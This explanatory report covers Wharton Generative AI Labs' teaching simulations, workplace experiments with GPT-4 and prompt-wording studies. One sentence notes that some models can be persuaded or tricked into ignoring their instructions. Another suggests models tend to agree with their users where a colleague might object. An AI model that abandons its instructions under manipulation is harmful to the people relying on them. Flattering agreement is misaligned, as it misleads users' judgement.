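# Wharton Generative AI Labs and the applied AI research of Ethan and Lilach Mollick

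## What are the Wharton Generative AI Labs, and what have they built for teachers?

The Wharton Generative AI Labs (GAIL) are a research and software group at the Wharton School, the University of Pennsylvania's business school. Ethan Mollick, a management professor there, founded them with Lilach Mollick, who has a doctorate in education and works on teaching methods. The group studies how generative AI affects work and learning, and it builds software to try out its ideas, much of it for teachers.

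The labs date from 2024. In May of that year the Wharton School (2024) announced an AI & Analytics Initiative, which brought new funds for research and teaching, ChatGPT licences for MBA students and a plan for an open-source platform for developing AI prototypes quickly. The labs started under that initiative, according to Wharton Magazine, and by July a paper on classroom simulations carried their name. Both Mollicks co-directed the labs at first. The labs' *About Us* page now lists Ethan Mollick as faculty director, Laura Zarrow as executive director and Lilach Mollick as co-founder and senior fellow.

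The labs' money comes largely from donors. In December 2024 Mark Pincus, founder of the games company Zynga, gave $5 million, their largest gift to that point. The money is for a new unit that studies how organisations can work with AI, according to the Wharton School's *Mark J. Pincus Pledges Visionary Gift to Elevate Generative AI Applications* (2024). Three family foundations (Bezos, Walton and Schusterman) paid for Primer, the group's most ambitious teaching tool. The labs also have ties to the companies whose products they study. The Mollicks teach an online course for educators that Wharton made with OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT (BusinessBecause, 2024). One of the labs' senior fellows leads product for Google AI Studio.

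A few terms recur throughout this work. A language model is an AI system that is trained on large amounts of text and produces text in response to text. A prompt is the instructions and material a user gives the model. An AI agent is a language model set up to carry out a task over several steps, often with tools such as web search. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions that researchers use to compare models. To study how AI affects people, researchers can run a randomised experiment, which assigns participants to conditions by chance so that a difference in outcome is likely due to the condition rather than to who was in it.

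### From classroom games to prompts

The labs' teaching tools grew out of earlier work on educational simulations, in which students practise a skill in an invented situation that responds to their choices. Ethan Mollick used these simulations in his entrepreneurship classes. He rebuilt some of them with Sarah Toms, then director of Wharton's Learning Lab, and the two later founded Wharton Interactive, where Lilach Mollick became director of pedagogy. In one of its games, The Saturn Parable, business executives spend two days as the crew of a mission to Saturn, practising crisis management and teamwork. In an interview with the school's magazine, Knowledge at Wharton, Ethan Mollick compared the games to flight simulators and said managers should be able to fail a few times in practice before they do the real job.

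He also said in that interview that early studies had found a learning gain of a full standard deviation over control groups, enough to lift an average student above roughly 84 percent of the comparison group. Few teaching methods come close to that. Mollick said the research was in its early days and gave no details of the studies, so the figure is best read as a sign of the founders' hopes.

Cost was the obstacle to making educational games. Toms told Wharton Interactive that one usually takes years and hundreds of thousands of dollars to build. Designers had to script the characters and the branches of the story in advance, but a language model can generate both during play. Within months of ChatGPT's release in late 2022, the Mollicks were writing about what it could do in a classroom.

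*Assigning AI* (Mollick and Mollick, June 2023) describes seven roles that a teacher could have a language model play for students. For each, it gives a theory of why the role should help, a sample prompt to paste in and a warning.

| Role | What the AI does | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Mentor | Gives feedback on work in progress | Students accept faulty feedback unchecked |
| Tutor | Explains a topic directly | Patchy knowledge and invented facts |
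| Coach | Prompts students to reflect on their own learning | Wrong tone for the student, or wrong advice |
| Teammate | Offers a group other points of view | Errors, and friction with group members |
| Student | Listens while the student explains | Invented facts and arguing derail the lesson |
| Simulator | Stages a situation for practice | A poorly judged level of realism |
| Tool | Helps students do more in the same time | Students hand over the thinking as well as the work |

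The Mollicks advised teachers to hold students responsible for checking the AI's output. In the mentor exercise, for instance, students submit a report of the conversation and a reflection on which advice they plan to follow and which they plan to ignore. The Mollicks called these uses "largely untested" and found that only GPT-4 followed the prompts consistently at the time.

Ten months later, in *Instructors as Innovators*, Mollick and Mollick (2024) argued that teachers should design the roles themselves. A prompt in ordinary English can now do what once took a programmer, and teachers already have the skills it requires (giving directions, breaking a task into steps, noticing when someone has not understood). They also know their students and can see whether an exercise works. No school system has to buy or approve anything, and teachers who dislike the idea can choose not to do it. The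 paper includes prompts for teachers to adapt, such as a negotiation exercise and a groupthink scenario for students to analyze. It also includes "blueprints", which are prompts that have the AI interview a teacher and then write a prompt for them. The labs have since published a larger library of such prompts.

*Instructors as Innovators* has had more than 25,000 downloads from the research repository SSRN. In the paper, Mollick and Mollick warn that a model may repeat common misconceptions (it may recommend teaching to "learning styles", which is a myth), get stuck in a loop or argue with a student. They therefore give teachers nine questions to settle before a class uses any prompt, including whether it works every time, whether it still works when a student refuses to play along, and whether it behaves the same way on a different model. This testing weakens the case for teachers as designers,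 because it is a lot of unpaid work and some of it needs repeating whenever a company updates its model.

### PitchQuest

The labs built PitchQuest themselves. *AI Agents and Education* (Mollick, Mollick and colleagues, 2024) describes the prototype, in which students practise pitching a business idea to a venture capitalist, someone who invests in young companies. By then the team had been working on simulations for ten years, and students had played them over 100,000 times.

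PitchQuest uses five agents, each a separate instance of GPT-4 with its own instructions. The student fills in a short survey, watches a video lesson from a human expert and asks a Mentor agent questions. The Mentor may give hints but may not write the pitch. The student then chooses one of three investor characters to pitch to, and an Evaluator agent reads the transcript and offers advice. The other two agents report to the teacher. A Progress agent writes two sentences on each student, one about a strength and one about a difficulty, and a Class Insights agent turns those notes into a report on the whole class. The labs split the reporting between two agents because GPT-4 could not process every transcript at once.

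The Investor agent best shows how the system stays on course. Each of its replies has labelled parts, and the student sees only the spoken one. The hidden parts contain a running grade, a note on what the pitch still lacks, a plan for the next question and a flag for whether the conversation is over. In a sample exchange, a student pitches an app for raising virtual dragons in augmented reality. The agent calls it fascinating and asks who it is for, but gives the pitch a hidden grade of C because the student has named neither a target audience nor an advantage over rival apps. The software sends the hidden notes back to the model with the rest of the conversation, so the model's next question can build on its assessment. After nine messages from the student, the software tells the model to start wrapping up, and a limit of twelve replies prevents a runaway conversation.

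Mollick and colleagues found that GPT-4 role-played pitches and negotiations well but had trouble with difficult conversations, conflict and ethical dilemmas. A safe place to rehearse would be especially welcome for the situations it struggled with. In their paper, they reported no results on learning but said an evaluation was under way.

### How Primer turns a lesson into a simulation

PitchQuest teaches one skill and took a team of specialists to build. In November 2026, the labs released Primer, open-source software that is meant to let any teacher produce a simulation on any lesson by talking about the lesson. The paper *Primer* (Mollick, Mollick and colleagues, 2026) describes the whole system, including the instructions for its agents.

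An Intake agent first interviews the teacher, by voice or by typing, asking one question at a time. It asks about the lesson, the students' level, what they already know, where they usually go wrong, and how the teacher currently teaches and assesses the topic. The teacher can upload lesson plans and marking criteria, and the agent looks up the official curriculum if the teacher mentions one. It also presses the teacher to narrow the aim to one or two things that students should understand or be able to do afterwards. It then compares three possible scenarios in a journal and proposes only the one it selects.

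A Design agent then writes up the plan as a design document covering the learning objectives, the evidence that would count as success, the story, the characters, the stakes and how the exercise should adjust to a struggling or a strong student. The teacher checks a short summary of the goals, reads the full document and can ask for changes. Primer doesn't start building until the teacher approves the design and presses a button.

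Three more agents then work unsupervised from the design document that the teacher approved. The Casting Director fits the approved characters into ready-made templates, the Image Generation agent draws a picture for each scene, and the Experience Builder puts the pieces together, gives every character a voice and checks the result.

The student meets three characters over 20 to 30 minutes. A mentor finds out what the student already knows and supplies the facts needed for the task. A practice character then tests that knowledge. The agent behind this character reads the mentoring transcript to set the starting difficulty, but the character must act as if the mentoring session never happened. Finally, a feedback agent, usually the mentor again, discusses specific moments from the transcript with the student. The teacher receives reports on each student and on the class, according to Wharton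 Generative AI Labs' *The Primer Project*.

Practice comes in two modes. In Roleplay, the student pursues a goal against someone with their own aims, as in a negotiation or an interview. In Teachback, the student explains an idea to a character who does not yet understand it, and has to revise the explanation in response to the character's questions. Teachback is based on the idea that explaining something exposes gaps in one's knowledge. Mollick and colleagues also cite earlier research suggesting that learners try harder when they feel responsible for a pupil, even a computerised one. Roleplay developed from the simulator role and Teachback from the student role, two of the seven roles of 2023.

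The labs included a sample lesson on persuasive speech in the Design agent's instructions as a model to follow, and it shows how the parts work together. The lesson is for tenth graders (ages 15 to 16) who have seen the terms ethos, pathos and logos (appeals to credibility, emotion and logic) but have never had to use them under pressure. The student plays a speechwriter one week before an election. Sarah, the campaign manager, explains that the candidate trails by ten points among young voters. She teaches ethos with Lincoln's Gettysburg Address, pathos with Martin Luther King's "I Have a Dream" and logos with a figure for youth turnout. She also shows a slide on the candidate's policies, including a vote on Bill 241.

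Then the student faces Alex, a college journalist who moderates the town hall and has no patience for spin. Alex interrupts students who rely on emotion alone to ask for the plan, and asks those who balance the three appeals a harder question about the vote on Bill 241. Sarah's slide matters here because the labs want the challenge to be using information, and never want students to have to make it up. Afterwards Sarah returns to review the performance, and her main lesson is that a sceptical audience has to trust a speaker before an emotional appeal will work.

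Mollick and colleagues argue that a half-hour conversation needs this much machinery because a language model can give a sound account of good teaching and still not teach well. Left to itself, it tends to help too quickly, drift out of character or lose track of the lesson while still sounding coherent. Primer therefore records everything in transcripts, journals and checklists, and passes these from one agent to the next so that no agent has to rely on its memory of the whole. The team expects better models to make some of this unnecessary. It also offers a prompt that a coding agent can use to build its own version of Primer from the paper, which may take several hours and some paid use of a model.

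Primer also changes the teacher's role. In *Instructors as Innovators*, the teacher writes or at least edits the prompt, then tests it. With Primer, the teacher answers questions and approves a plan. This is far less work, but the plan is only a description. Designers of the old scripted games could inspect every branch in advance, whereas a Primer conversation does not exist until a student starts talking. The team says it is an open question whether teachers can reliably judge the quality of a generated simulation, which matters because the teacher's approval is Primer's main safeguard.

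### What the tests with teachers found

Between February and June 2026, the labs tested Primer with schoolteachers, one at a time, from public and private schools and in subjects from science to literature. In a two-hour recorded video call, each teacher built a simulation, played through it as a student would, and answered questions about it. Staff noted whether the design matched what the teacher had asked for, where the teacher hesitated, and how well the simulation adjusted its difficulty.

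They found many faults in Primer. It misheard people, picked up background noise and sometimes failed to pass information from one agent to the next. Its design documents were too detailed. Some simulations strayed from the learning goal, and some agents helped students too soon, which Primer's design is supposed to prevent.

The team then fixed several problems. Primer had been talking over teachers because it treated a pause as the end of their turn, so the team made it wait longer. Better voice models later made this fix unnecessary. The unticked boxes on an on-screen progress checklist confused people, so the team removed the checklist and had Primer say aloud that the interview was about halfway done. The team also added a display showing which agent was working and on what, and moved controls that had been scattered across the screen into a single window.

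Mollick and colleagues quote favorable comments, including one from a teacher who said that the "questions it asked were questions I would ask." This is useful evidence that the interview captures what teachers mean, but weak evidence for anything more, because the account of the sessions omits the number of participants and the people playing the student were teachers who already knew the material.

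Mollick and colleagues write that the sessions "do not establish its effectiveness as a learning intervention", and that only formal research with students in real classrooms could. They have not tested Primer across languages or cultures or reviewed it against American student-privacy law, and they leave that legal review to any school that wants to use it. They also note a problem with marking, since two students in the same simulation may meet quite different challenges. This makes their performances hard to compare, and a student could lose credit for a skill the conversation never required.

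### Trials of AI in learning

There is decent evidence that simulations help people learn, and both the PitchQuest and Primer papers rely on it. But most of that evidence comes from simulations that people designed and scripted. For AI that talks to students, the closest trials tested chatbots and tutors, and their results conflict.

*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment in high school mathematics. Once they lost access, students who had practised with an ordinary chatbot did worse than students who had never had one. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this harm. Mollick and colleagues cite the trial as a reason for Primer's structure, and it supports their worry about models that help too readily. Hamsa Bastani's later work had more encouraging results. Knowledge at Wharton's *How Personalized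 AI Tutors Can Help Students Learn* (2026) describes research in which AI tutoring improved learning by copying what good human instructors do.

Three trials from 2026 had different results. In *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone*, Google DeepMind (2026) found that using its Gemini tutor for eight weeks in teacher-led lessons raised mathematics scores by 0.26 standard deviations, more than pupils there typically gain in a year. Stronger pupils benefited most. In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) studied 18 middle schools in Tennessee that used the Khan Academy learning site with an AI tutor added. Students seldom opened the tutor, and the gains were small and similar to those the site produces without it. In *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring*, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared sections of the same course across 30 instructors at an American university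 and found that final grades were 0.37 standard deviations lower where students had access to an AI tutor.

None of these numbers transfers to Primer, because a tutor that explains algebra does a different job from a journalist who heckles a speechwriter. The Sierra Leone result does fit the labs' bet that AI works best when a teacher directs it. The Tennessee result is a reason for caution about any tool that students are free to ignore, and the university result shows that access to a tutor can leave students worse off. A fair trial of Primer would assign some classes to Sarah and Alex and others to an ordinary speech exercise of the same length. Some weeks later, every student would argue a case to a sceptical person, without AI.

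## What happens to professional work when people use AI?

The labs' founders have better evidence on work than on teaching. Two large randomised experiments measured how GPT-4 affected the performance of professionals at big companies on tasks much like their own. Researchers at Harvard Business School led both studies. Ethan Mollick co-authored both, and Lilach Mollick co-authored the second. The first took place before the labs existed.

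Both experiments concern augmentation, in which AI helps a person do a job. Automation, in which AI does the job instead, needs a different kind of test.

### The consultants and the jagged frontier

In 2023, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues studied 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group for *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2026). They released a first version of the paper that September, and *Organization Science* published the final one in March 2026.

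Each consultant first did a task without AI to give the researchers a baseline. The researchers then randomly assigned each consultant to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 plus videos and documents on writing prompts. The consultants had reason to try hard, because supervisors learned who came in the top 20 percent, and consultants in the bottom 5 percent lost a credit that counts towards the annual bonus.

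About half of them (385 people) developed a new shoe for a neglected market. They had 18 tasks, such as proposing ten ideas, dividing the market into segments and drafting a press release. The other 373 worked on a business case. They had to tell a chief executive which of the company's brands had the most room to grow, using a spreadsheet and notes from interviews with company insiders. The spreadsheet looked complete, but details in the interviews changed the answer. The researchers wanted a problem that consultants would usually solve and that GPT-4 would get wrong if someone simply pasted it in. They tested both sets several times beforehand to make sure GPT-4 did well on the shoe tasks and badly on the brand case.

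| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and prompt training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe: quality of answers (out of 10) | 4.4 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| Shoe: share of tasks finished | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Shoe: minutes to reach the last task | 84 | 61 | 65 |
| Brands: correct recommendation | 84% | 71% | 60% |
| Brands: minutes spent | 38 | 31 | 26 |
| Brands: coherence and persuasiveness (out of 10) | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

On the shoe tasks, the consultants with AI finished 12.2 percent more tasks than those without it, worked 25.1 percent faster and scored about 32 percent higher for quality. On the brand case, they were 19 percentage points less likely to get the right answer.

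MBA students marked the shoe answers without knowing who had used AI. When footwear designers marked the same 18 tasks again, the gains were slightly larger, so the students' marks did not simply reflect smooth business prose. The designers also rated each shoe idea for creativity alone, and on that measure the gain was only 12 to 14 percent, less than half the headline figure.

Consultants who scored in the bottom half on the baseline task gained more from AI than those in the top half, though both groups gained. This finding is behind the common claim that AI levels out differences in skill. But it compares each half's first score with its second, and only among people who used AI. People who do badly on one test tend to do better on the next anyway, so GPT-4 may not have caused all of the catching up.

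Dell'Acqua and colleagues call the boundary between tasks AI does well and tasks it does badly the "jagged frontier". This boundary does not follow how hard the tasks seem to people, so two tasks in the same afternoon's work can look equally difficult and fall on opposite sides.

Users can't easily tell which tasks AI does well. Language models have abilities that their developers did not plan, and the developers give little guidance on what the models are good for. A wrong answer also reads as well as a right one. On the brand case, people with AI wrote more coherent and persuasive recommendations even when they had picked the wrong brand, so a manager who judged the recommendations by the quality of their arguments would have been misled.

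Consultants who had seen the training material on prompting did worse on the brand case than those who had only GPT-4, although the evidence for this difference is fairly weak (it is significant at the 10 percent level but not at the usual 5 percent). The trained consultants also spent the least time on the case. Perhaps the training made them trust GPT-4 more.

The researchers used only one brand case, and they designed it to make GPT-4 fail. The result shows that AI can make skilled, motivated people worse at their own job, but not how often that happens. Likewise, the 32 percent gain doesn't show how often AI helps, since the researchers chose tasks that GPT-4 did well. Ordinary consulting work includes both kinds of task, in unknown proportions.

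In one follow-up by members of the team, Randazzo and colleagues (2025) argue that professionals who try to check a model's answer can get a flood of persuasive arguments in return. If so, the common advice to keep a human in the loop offers less protection than it seems to.

### One person with AI, or two people without it

The consultants had worked alone, but most professional work happens in groups. In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues (2026) studied AI use in group work at Procter & Gamble, the consumer goods company. They first released the results in 2025.

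The experiment ran between May and July 2024 with 791 professionals, who each spent a day in an online workshop working on real problems from their own part of the business, such as baby care or grooming. They were randomly assigned to work alone or in pairs, with or without a tool based on GPT-4. Each pair had one person from research and development and one from the commercial side, because that is how the company usually starts a new product. People with AI also had an hour of training. Experts then scored the proposals without knowing which condition each came from.

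The table gives quality and mood in standard deviations relative to people who worked alone without AI.

| | Quality | Share of proposals in the top tenth | Rise in positive mood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no AI | 0 | 6% | 0 |
| Pair, no AI | 0.24 | 10% | 0.27 |
| Alone, with AI | 0.37 | 8% | 0.46 |
| Pair, with AI | 0.39 | 15% | 0.64 |

One person with AI did at least as well as two people without it. A gain of 0.37 standard deviations would lift an average proposal above about 64 percent of those from people working alone without AI.

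The case for giving AI to pairs is much weaker. Pairs with AI scored 0.15 higher than pairs without it, a gap that could easily be chance. They produced the largest share of proposals in the top tenth, which matters to a company that hopes for one big success rather than many decent ideas, but their lead over pairs without AI and individuals with AI was not statistically significant by the usual standard. A firm would be taking a risk if it relied on this experiment either to halve its teams or to keep them in the hope of getting more top proposals.

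AI also changed the kinds of ideas people had. Researchers who worked alone without it proposed technical solutions and commercial staff proposed marketable ones, but that difference disappeared when they used AI. AI also helped employees who rarely worked on new products. Working alone with it, they did about as well as pairs that included someone experienced.

The proposals written with AI were more similar to one another in meaning, a drawback that appears only in a note in the paper. Although each person ranged more widely, the company may have ended up with less variety overall.

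The workshop also had people list five ideas and choose one to develop, so the researchers could see where AI helped. AI improved the ideas but didn't make people better at choosing among them. Pairs without AI picked their best idea about half the time, while people with AI did so about 37 percent of the time. Dell'Acqua and colleagues suggest that a model tends to agree with its user where a colleague might object, and that people may not think as hard about ideas they did not fully work out themselves. The AI users still did better overall because they had better ideas to choose from.

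A large share of them kept more than three quarters of the AI's sentences in their final text, so in those cases the experts were mostly grading GPT-4's writing. The proposals scored higher for novelty and likely impact but no higher for feasibility.

People who worked with AI said they felt more excited and energetic after the task, and less anxious and frustrated. This goes against the fear that AI makes work bleak, but it covers a single day with a new tool. The participants had also signed up for a programme to learn about generative AI, but some spent the day without it. The researchers first measured mood after people knew how they would be working, which should account for any initial disappointment at not getting AI, but not for boredom later.

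Procter & Gamble has a stake in these results. Four of the authors work there, another had been its paid consultant, and the company gave money to the Harvard institute behind the study. However, the researchers registered their main questions in advance and had the work marked blind.

### Building a company around AI

Both experiments introduced AI into a task without changing the company. In *Beyond Copy-and-Paste* (2026), Zimran Ahmed asked what happens when the company changes too. Ahmed, a senior fellow at the labs who has worked in the games industry, led 20 interviews with people at game studios in the United States and Europe.

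The established studios all began by giving staff a secure chatbot, usually without training. Ahmed calls this "copy-and-paste AI" because someone has to copy text into the chat window and back out. People wrote their memos faster, but the studios otherwise worked as they had before.

Managers then tried to automate whole processes and got stuck. A process that involves several teams depends on tacit knowledge, unwritten rules that somebody has to write down before an AI can follow them. Some employees were wary of doing so, because having knowledge that nobody else has makes a person hard to replace. Artists were the most worried, and the finance chief of one mobile studio recalled several crisis meetings.

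People benefited more when they used AI for work close to their own that they already partly understood. One product manager wanted to query his company's messy database without waiting for the data team. He listed every oddity he knew of in a text file, gave the file to the model with each request, and added to it whenever a query failed. Over several months, the failure rate fell from 70 to 80 percent to about 5 percent. At another studio, a script written by ChatGPT let the finance team get figures by pressing a button instead of waiting two or three days.

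Only three of the 20 studios used AI throughout a team's work, and all three had set themselves up that way from the start. They kept their designs and procedures in text files that a model could read. One had just five technical staff, all generalists. An executive at a young studio said the team had made a short playable sample of a game in four weeks, when it would normally have taken four months.

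Interviews like these are good for finding out how people do something and where it goes wrong. The product manager's text file explains more about why AI works in one office and fails in the next than an average effect could. But interviews can't show how common any of this is, or what caused it. Every studio in the study had adopted AI to some degree, so the interviews missed any that had rejected it. The new studios were also small, had picked staff who liked the technology and had no old systems to maintain, any of which could make a team fast.

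The speed-ups are the weakest part, because people remembered or guessed them and nobody timed them. On the labs' website, Ahmed writes that studios built around AI are ahead "by an order of magnitude". But two of the four speed-ups listed there, for drawing icons and updating a financial model, appear in the full report as examples of people filling gaps in established studios. Ahmed is more careful about commercial success, and points out that a studio that makes games quickly still has to find players.

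The interviewees also described work that AI did badly. A model can write a strategy document, but a team that took no part in debating the strategy may not feel committed to it. That fits what happened at Procter & Gamble, where people using AI had better ideas but were worse at choosing among them.

The Pincus AI Lab, which Mark Pincus's gift funds, also mainly studies how to design an organisation around AI. Its *New Organizations for New Intelligences* raises the questions of how product strategy changes when a company can test several approaches at once, how to reward staff so that the whole organisation learns from their use of AI, and how to help leaders take a "maximalist approach". The reasoning is that everyone can buy the same tools, so the advantage goes to whoever uses them most boldly.

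The lab's main product so far is The Board, an AI advisory system for entrepreneurs and managers. It draws on faculty research, management theory and the experience of alumni, and a user might test a product idea with it or talk through a change of direction. The lab describes what The Board is for but offers no measure of how good its advice is. The brand case also shows a risk of adopting AI boldly, since a company that hands more of its work to AI will more often give it tasks outside the frontier without noticing.

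### Smaller gains and losses elsewhere

Other researchers have found less than the consultants' results would suggest. In their published article, Dell'Acqua and colleagues discuss several of these studies:

- In customer support, Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2025) found that less skilled workers gained from AI while the more skilled gained almost nothing.
- Choi and Schwarcz (2024) gave AI to law students in exams. The weakest improved enormously and the strongest got worse.
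- Otis and colleagues (2024) gave AI advice to small-business owners in Kenya and found no overall effect. Owners who were already doing well benefited, and those who were struggling did worse.

The Kenyan result matters most for The Board, which also offers business advice. A consultant in an experiment completes a defined task, while a business owner has to work out which problem to ask about, judge the advice and then carry it out. That would plausibly favour people who already have good judgement, which is the opposite of the levelling effect among the consultants.

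The two big experiments have other limits. The tasks lasted from under an hour to a day, so the experiments don't show how relying on a model for a year affects someone's skills. Both took place in large, selective companies that wanted their staff to use AI. Dell'Acqua and colleagues note that when people can choose whether to use AI, the early users are more often men and people who are confident with technology, which could widen gaps at work. The pairs at Procter & Gamble were mostly strangers meeting online, and a team that has worked together for years may have more to lose when AI replaces a colleague.

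Better performance at a task also does not guarantee a more secure job. Hui and colleagues (2024) found that generative AI reduced both employment and earnings for freelancers in affected occupations.

### How far the frontier has moved

The consultants used the April 2023 version of GPT-4, and the staff at Procter & Gamble used versions from 2024. A task that was outside the frontier then may well be inside it now. A model from late 2026 might find the catch in the interviews and name the right brand.

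Freelance work gives a rough idea of the change. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, collected 240 projects that professionals had already completed, in fields such as architecture, game development, product design and data analysis. The median project had taken a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. An AI agent gets the same brief and files and works alone. Human judges compare its work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

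In October 2025 the best agent produced passing work on 2.5 percent of projects. About eight months later, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 16.1 percent, according to The Decoder. In November 2026 its successor, Claude Fable 5.2, reached 41.3 percent, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra stood at 20.8 percent. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* explains that part of the rise came from testing newer models with better scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work through many steps.

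This test measures automation, so its results can't be compared directly with the 32 percent gain for consultants. It shows that AI can now complete many jobs on its own that it would have been useless for a year earlier. But the frontier remains, since about three in five projects fell short of what a client would accept.

Even a perfect score would not mean that AI could replace freelancers altogether, because Mazeika and colleagues left out physical work, work that involves dealing with people, and projects whose results take time to appear. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* that the projects are also well defined and mostly self-contained, whereas in a profession someone first has to find out what the client wants.

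## Does the wording of a request change how well an AI answers?

In the consulting experiment, training in prompt writing helped people only slightly on the shoe tasks and may have hurt them on the brand case. In the labs' four Prompting Science Reports, all from 2025, Lennart Meincke, Ethan and Lilach Mollick and Dan Shapiro tested popular advice that a model answers better if the user says please, offers it a tip, threatens it or tells it that it is a world-class physicist. On hard exam questions, none of these phrases reliably raised the average score. They did change how often a model got particular questions right, sometimes by a lot, but the team found no way to predict which questions a phrase would help.

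### Asking the same question a hundred times

A language model can answer the same question differently each time, yet many benchmark tests ask each question only once. In *Prompting Science Report 1*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) asked each question 100 times in each wording. They used GPQA Diamond, a benchmark of 198 four-option multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. People with doctorates in the relevant field get 65 percent right. Skilled people from other fields get 34 percent, even with full web access and more than half an hour per question. Guessing would get 25 percent.

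The team tested two models from mid-2024, GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini, with four wordings each, and collected 158,400 answers. They set the "temperature", which controls how random the choice of each word is, to zero. At that setting a model should always pick the most likely word, but the answers still varied.

When researchers ask a model each question 100 times, they have to decide what counts as a pass. A model that answers correctly 60 times passes if the standard is a simple majority (at least 51), but fails if at least 90 answers, or all 100, must be right. Meincke and colleagues used all three standards because they suit different purposes. Requiring 100 correct answers suits work where no mistake is acceptable, and requiring 90 suits work where people would tolerate about as many errors as a human makes. The majority standard suits someone who asks several times and takes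 the most common answer.

Computer scientists often use looser standards, such as PASS@100, which requires only one correct answer in 100 attempts. Another, CONSENSUS@100, requires the correct answer to come up more often than any other, so 26 correct answers can be enough when there are four options.

Most people ask a question once, which in the example gives them a 60 percent chance of a correct answer. If they ask five times and go with the majority, the chance rises to 68 percent, provided that each attempt is independent. This method helps only when the model is right more than half the time. If the model is right only 40 percent of the time, asking five times lowers the chance of a correct answer to 32 percent.

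### What politeness and formatting changed

The baseline prompt asked "What is the correct answer to this question" and told the model to reply in the form "The correct answer is" followed by its choice. A second version left out the formatting instruction, making it closer to how people normally ask. The other two versions changed the opening to "Please answer the following question" and "I order you to answer the following question."

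The table shows the approximate share of the 198 questions that each model passed. Each figure is the margin over guessing that Meincke and colleagues reported, plus the 25 percent expected from guessing.

| Model and prompt | All 100 right | At least 90 right | At least 51 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, formatted | 30% | 36% | 47% |
| GPT-4o, unformatted | 22% | 30% | 46% |
| GPT-4o, "Please" | 24% | 31% | 45% |
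| GPT-4o, "I order you" | 22% | 33% | 49% |
| GPT-4o-mini, formatted | 30% | 33% | 39% |
| GPT-4o-mini, unformatted | 17% | 23% | 42% |
| GPT-4o-mini, "Please" | 15% | 24% | 43% |
| GPT-4o-mini, "I order you" | 16% | 23% | 37% |

The pass mark affected the score more than any of the wordings did. With the formatted prompt, GPT-4o scored 47 percent when a simple majority of its answers to a question had to be right and 30 percent when all of them did, and a company could honestly advertise either number.

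Meincke and colleagues also report that neither model did significantly better than random guessing under the strictest standard. This comparison makes the models look worse than they were, because its 25 percent baseline fits only someone who picks one answer per question at random and repeats it on every run. Someone who guessed afresh on every run would get about 25 of 100 right on each question and would almost never reach a majority, let alone 100 out of 100. Both models were more accurate than a guesser, but they were unreliable.

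The formatting instruction had the clearest effect. Under the strictest standard, removing it lowered GPT-4o's score by 8.6 percentage points and GPT-4o-mini's by 12.1, although earlier research had suggested that such instructions might hurt performance. By simple majority, the difference was only about 1.5 points, in opposite directions for the two models, and could easily be chance. Meincke and colleagues call formatting "consistently important", but that is true only under the stricter pass marks. The instruction seems to have made the models more consistent without giving them more right answers overall. Perhaps a model's answers vary less when it must open with the answer than when it first writes a few paragraphs of reasoning, but the team did not test this.

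Comparing "Please" with "I order you" is the best test of tone, since those prompts differ only in their openings. GPT-4o did equally well with both under the strictest standard. By simple majority, it scored about four points higher with "I order you", but the difference was not statistically significant. GPT-4o-mini scored 6.6 points higher with "Please" by simple majority, a significant difference. This was the only significant result among six comparisons, and GPT-4o's majority scores went the other way, so it would be a mistake to base a rule on it.

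### How a phrase can matter and still not help

Tone made a big difference to some individual questions. On one question, GPT-4o's success rate was 61 percentage points higher with one opening than with the other, while on another it was 63 points lower with that same opening. With 100 runs of each wording, gaps this large are very unlikely to be luck.

These swings mostly cancelled out. Meincke and colleagues list the ten largest in each direction, which add up to 315 points one way and 399 the other. Spread over all 198 questions, the 84-point difference changes the average by less than half a point.

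A user who knew which opening suited which question could do much better than the average. But the team could identify the best opening only by running each question 200 times and checking the results against an answer key, and someone who has the answer key doesn't need the model. The variation between questions is probably also why so many people sincerely believe in prompting tricks. A person adds "please" to a question, gets a better answer and concludes that politeness helps, even though it might have made the answer to the next question worse.

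Meincke and colleagues say they don't know why wording affects particular questions the way it does. One plausible explanation is that the model gives two options nearly equal probability on those questions, so almost any change in the text can change its answer. If so, the word "please" may have no special effect, and swapping one neutral opening for another might change the answers just as much. Comparing two neutral openings could settle this, but the experiment didn't include that comparison.

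### Reasoning, rewards and roles

The second report, *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting* (2025), tested chain-of-thought prompts, which ask a model to reason step by step before it answers. Researchers had found in 2022 that these prompts helped with reasoning problems, but developers have since trained "reasoning models" to work through a problem without being asked. According to Wharton Generative AI Labs' *Research and Insights*, the prompt modestly improved the average performance of models without this training but made their answers more variable. Reasoning models gained very little from it and took 20 to 80 percent longer to answer.

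More variable answers can cancel the benefit of a better average. For example, a model might answer one test question correctly in all 100 runs and another in only 20, for an average of 60 percent. With a chain-of-thought prompt, it might answer them correctly in 95 and 45 runs, which raises the average to 70 percent, but it would no longer get either question right every time. Someone brainstorming might welcome that change, but a pharmacist checking doses would not.

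For the third report, *I'll pay you or I'll kill you — but will you care?* (August 2025), the team threatened models and offered them tips. Neither significantly improved results on difficult benchmarks. As with politeness, results on some questions changed dramatically, but the team found no reliable way to predict which ones. In separate studies, the labs found that some models can be persuaded or tricked into ignoring their instructions.

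The fourth, *Playing Pretend* (late 2025), tested persona prompts, which tell a model to answer as a certain kind of person. Telling a model that it was a world-class expert did not reliably make it more accurate, and assigning it expertise in the wrong field sometimes made it less accurate. Accuracy often fell when models were told to answer as a layperson, a young child or a toddler.

So a persona could lower a score much more easily than raise one. This makes sense if a model can answer below its ability to suit a character, but can't gain knowledge by being told it has it. Similarly, in the first report, Meincke and colleagues saw no noticeable change in average performance when they removed the phrase telling the model it was "a very intelligent assistant" from their standard set-up.

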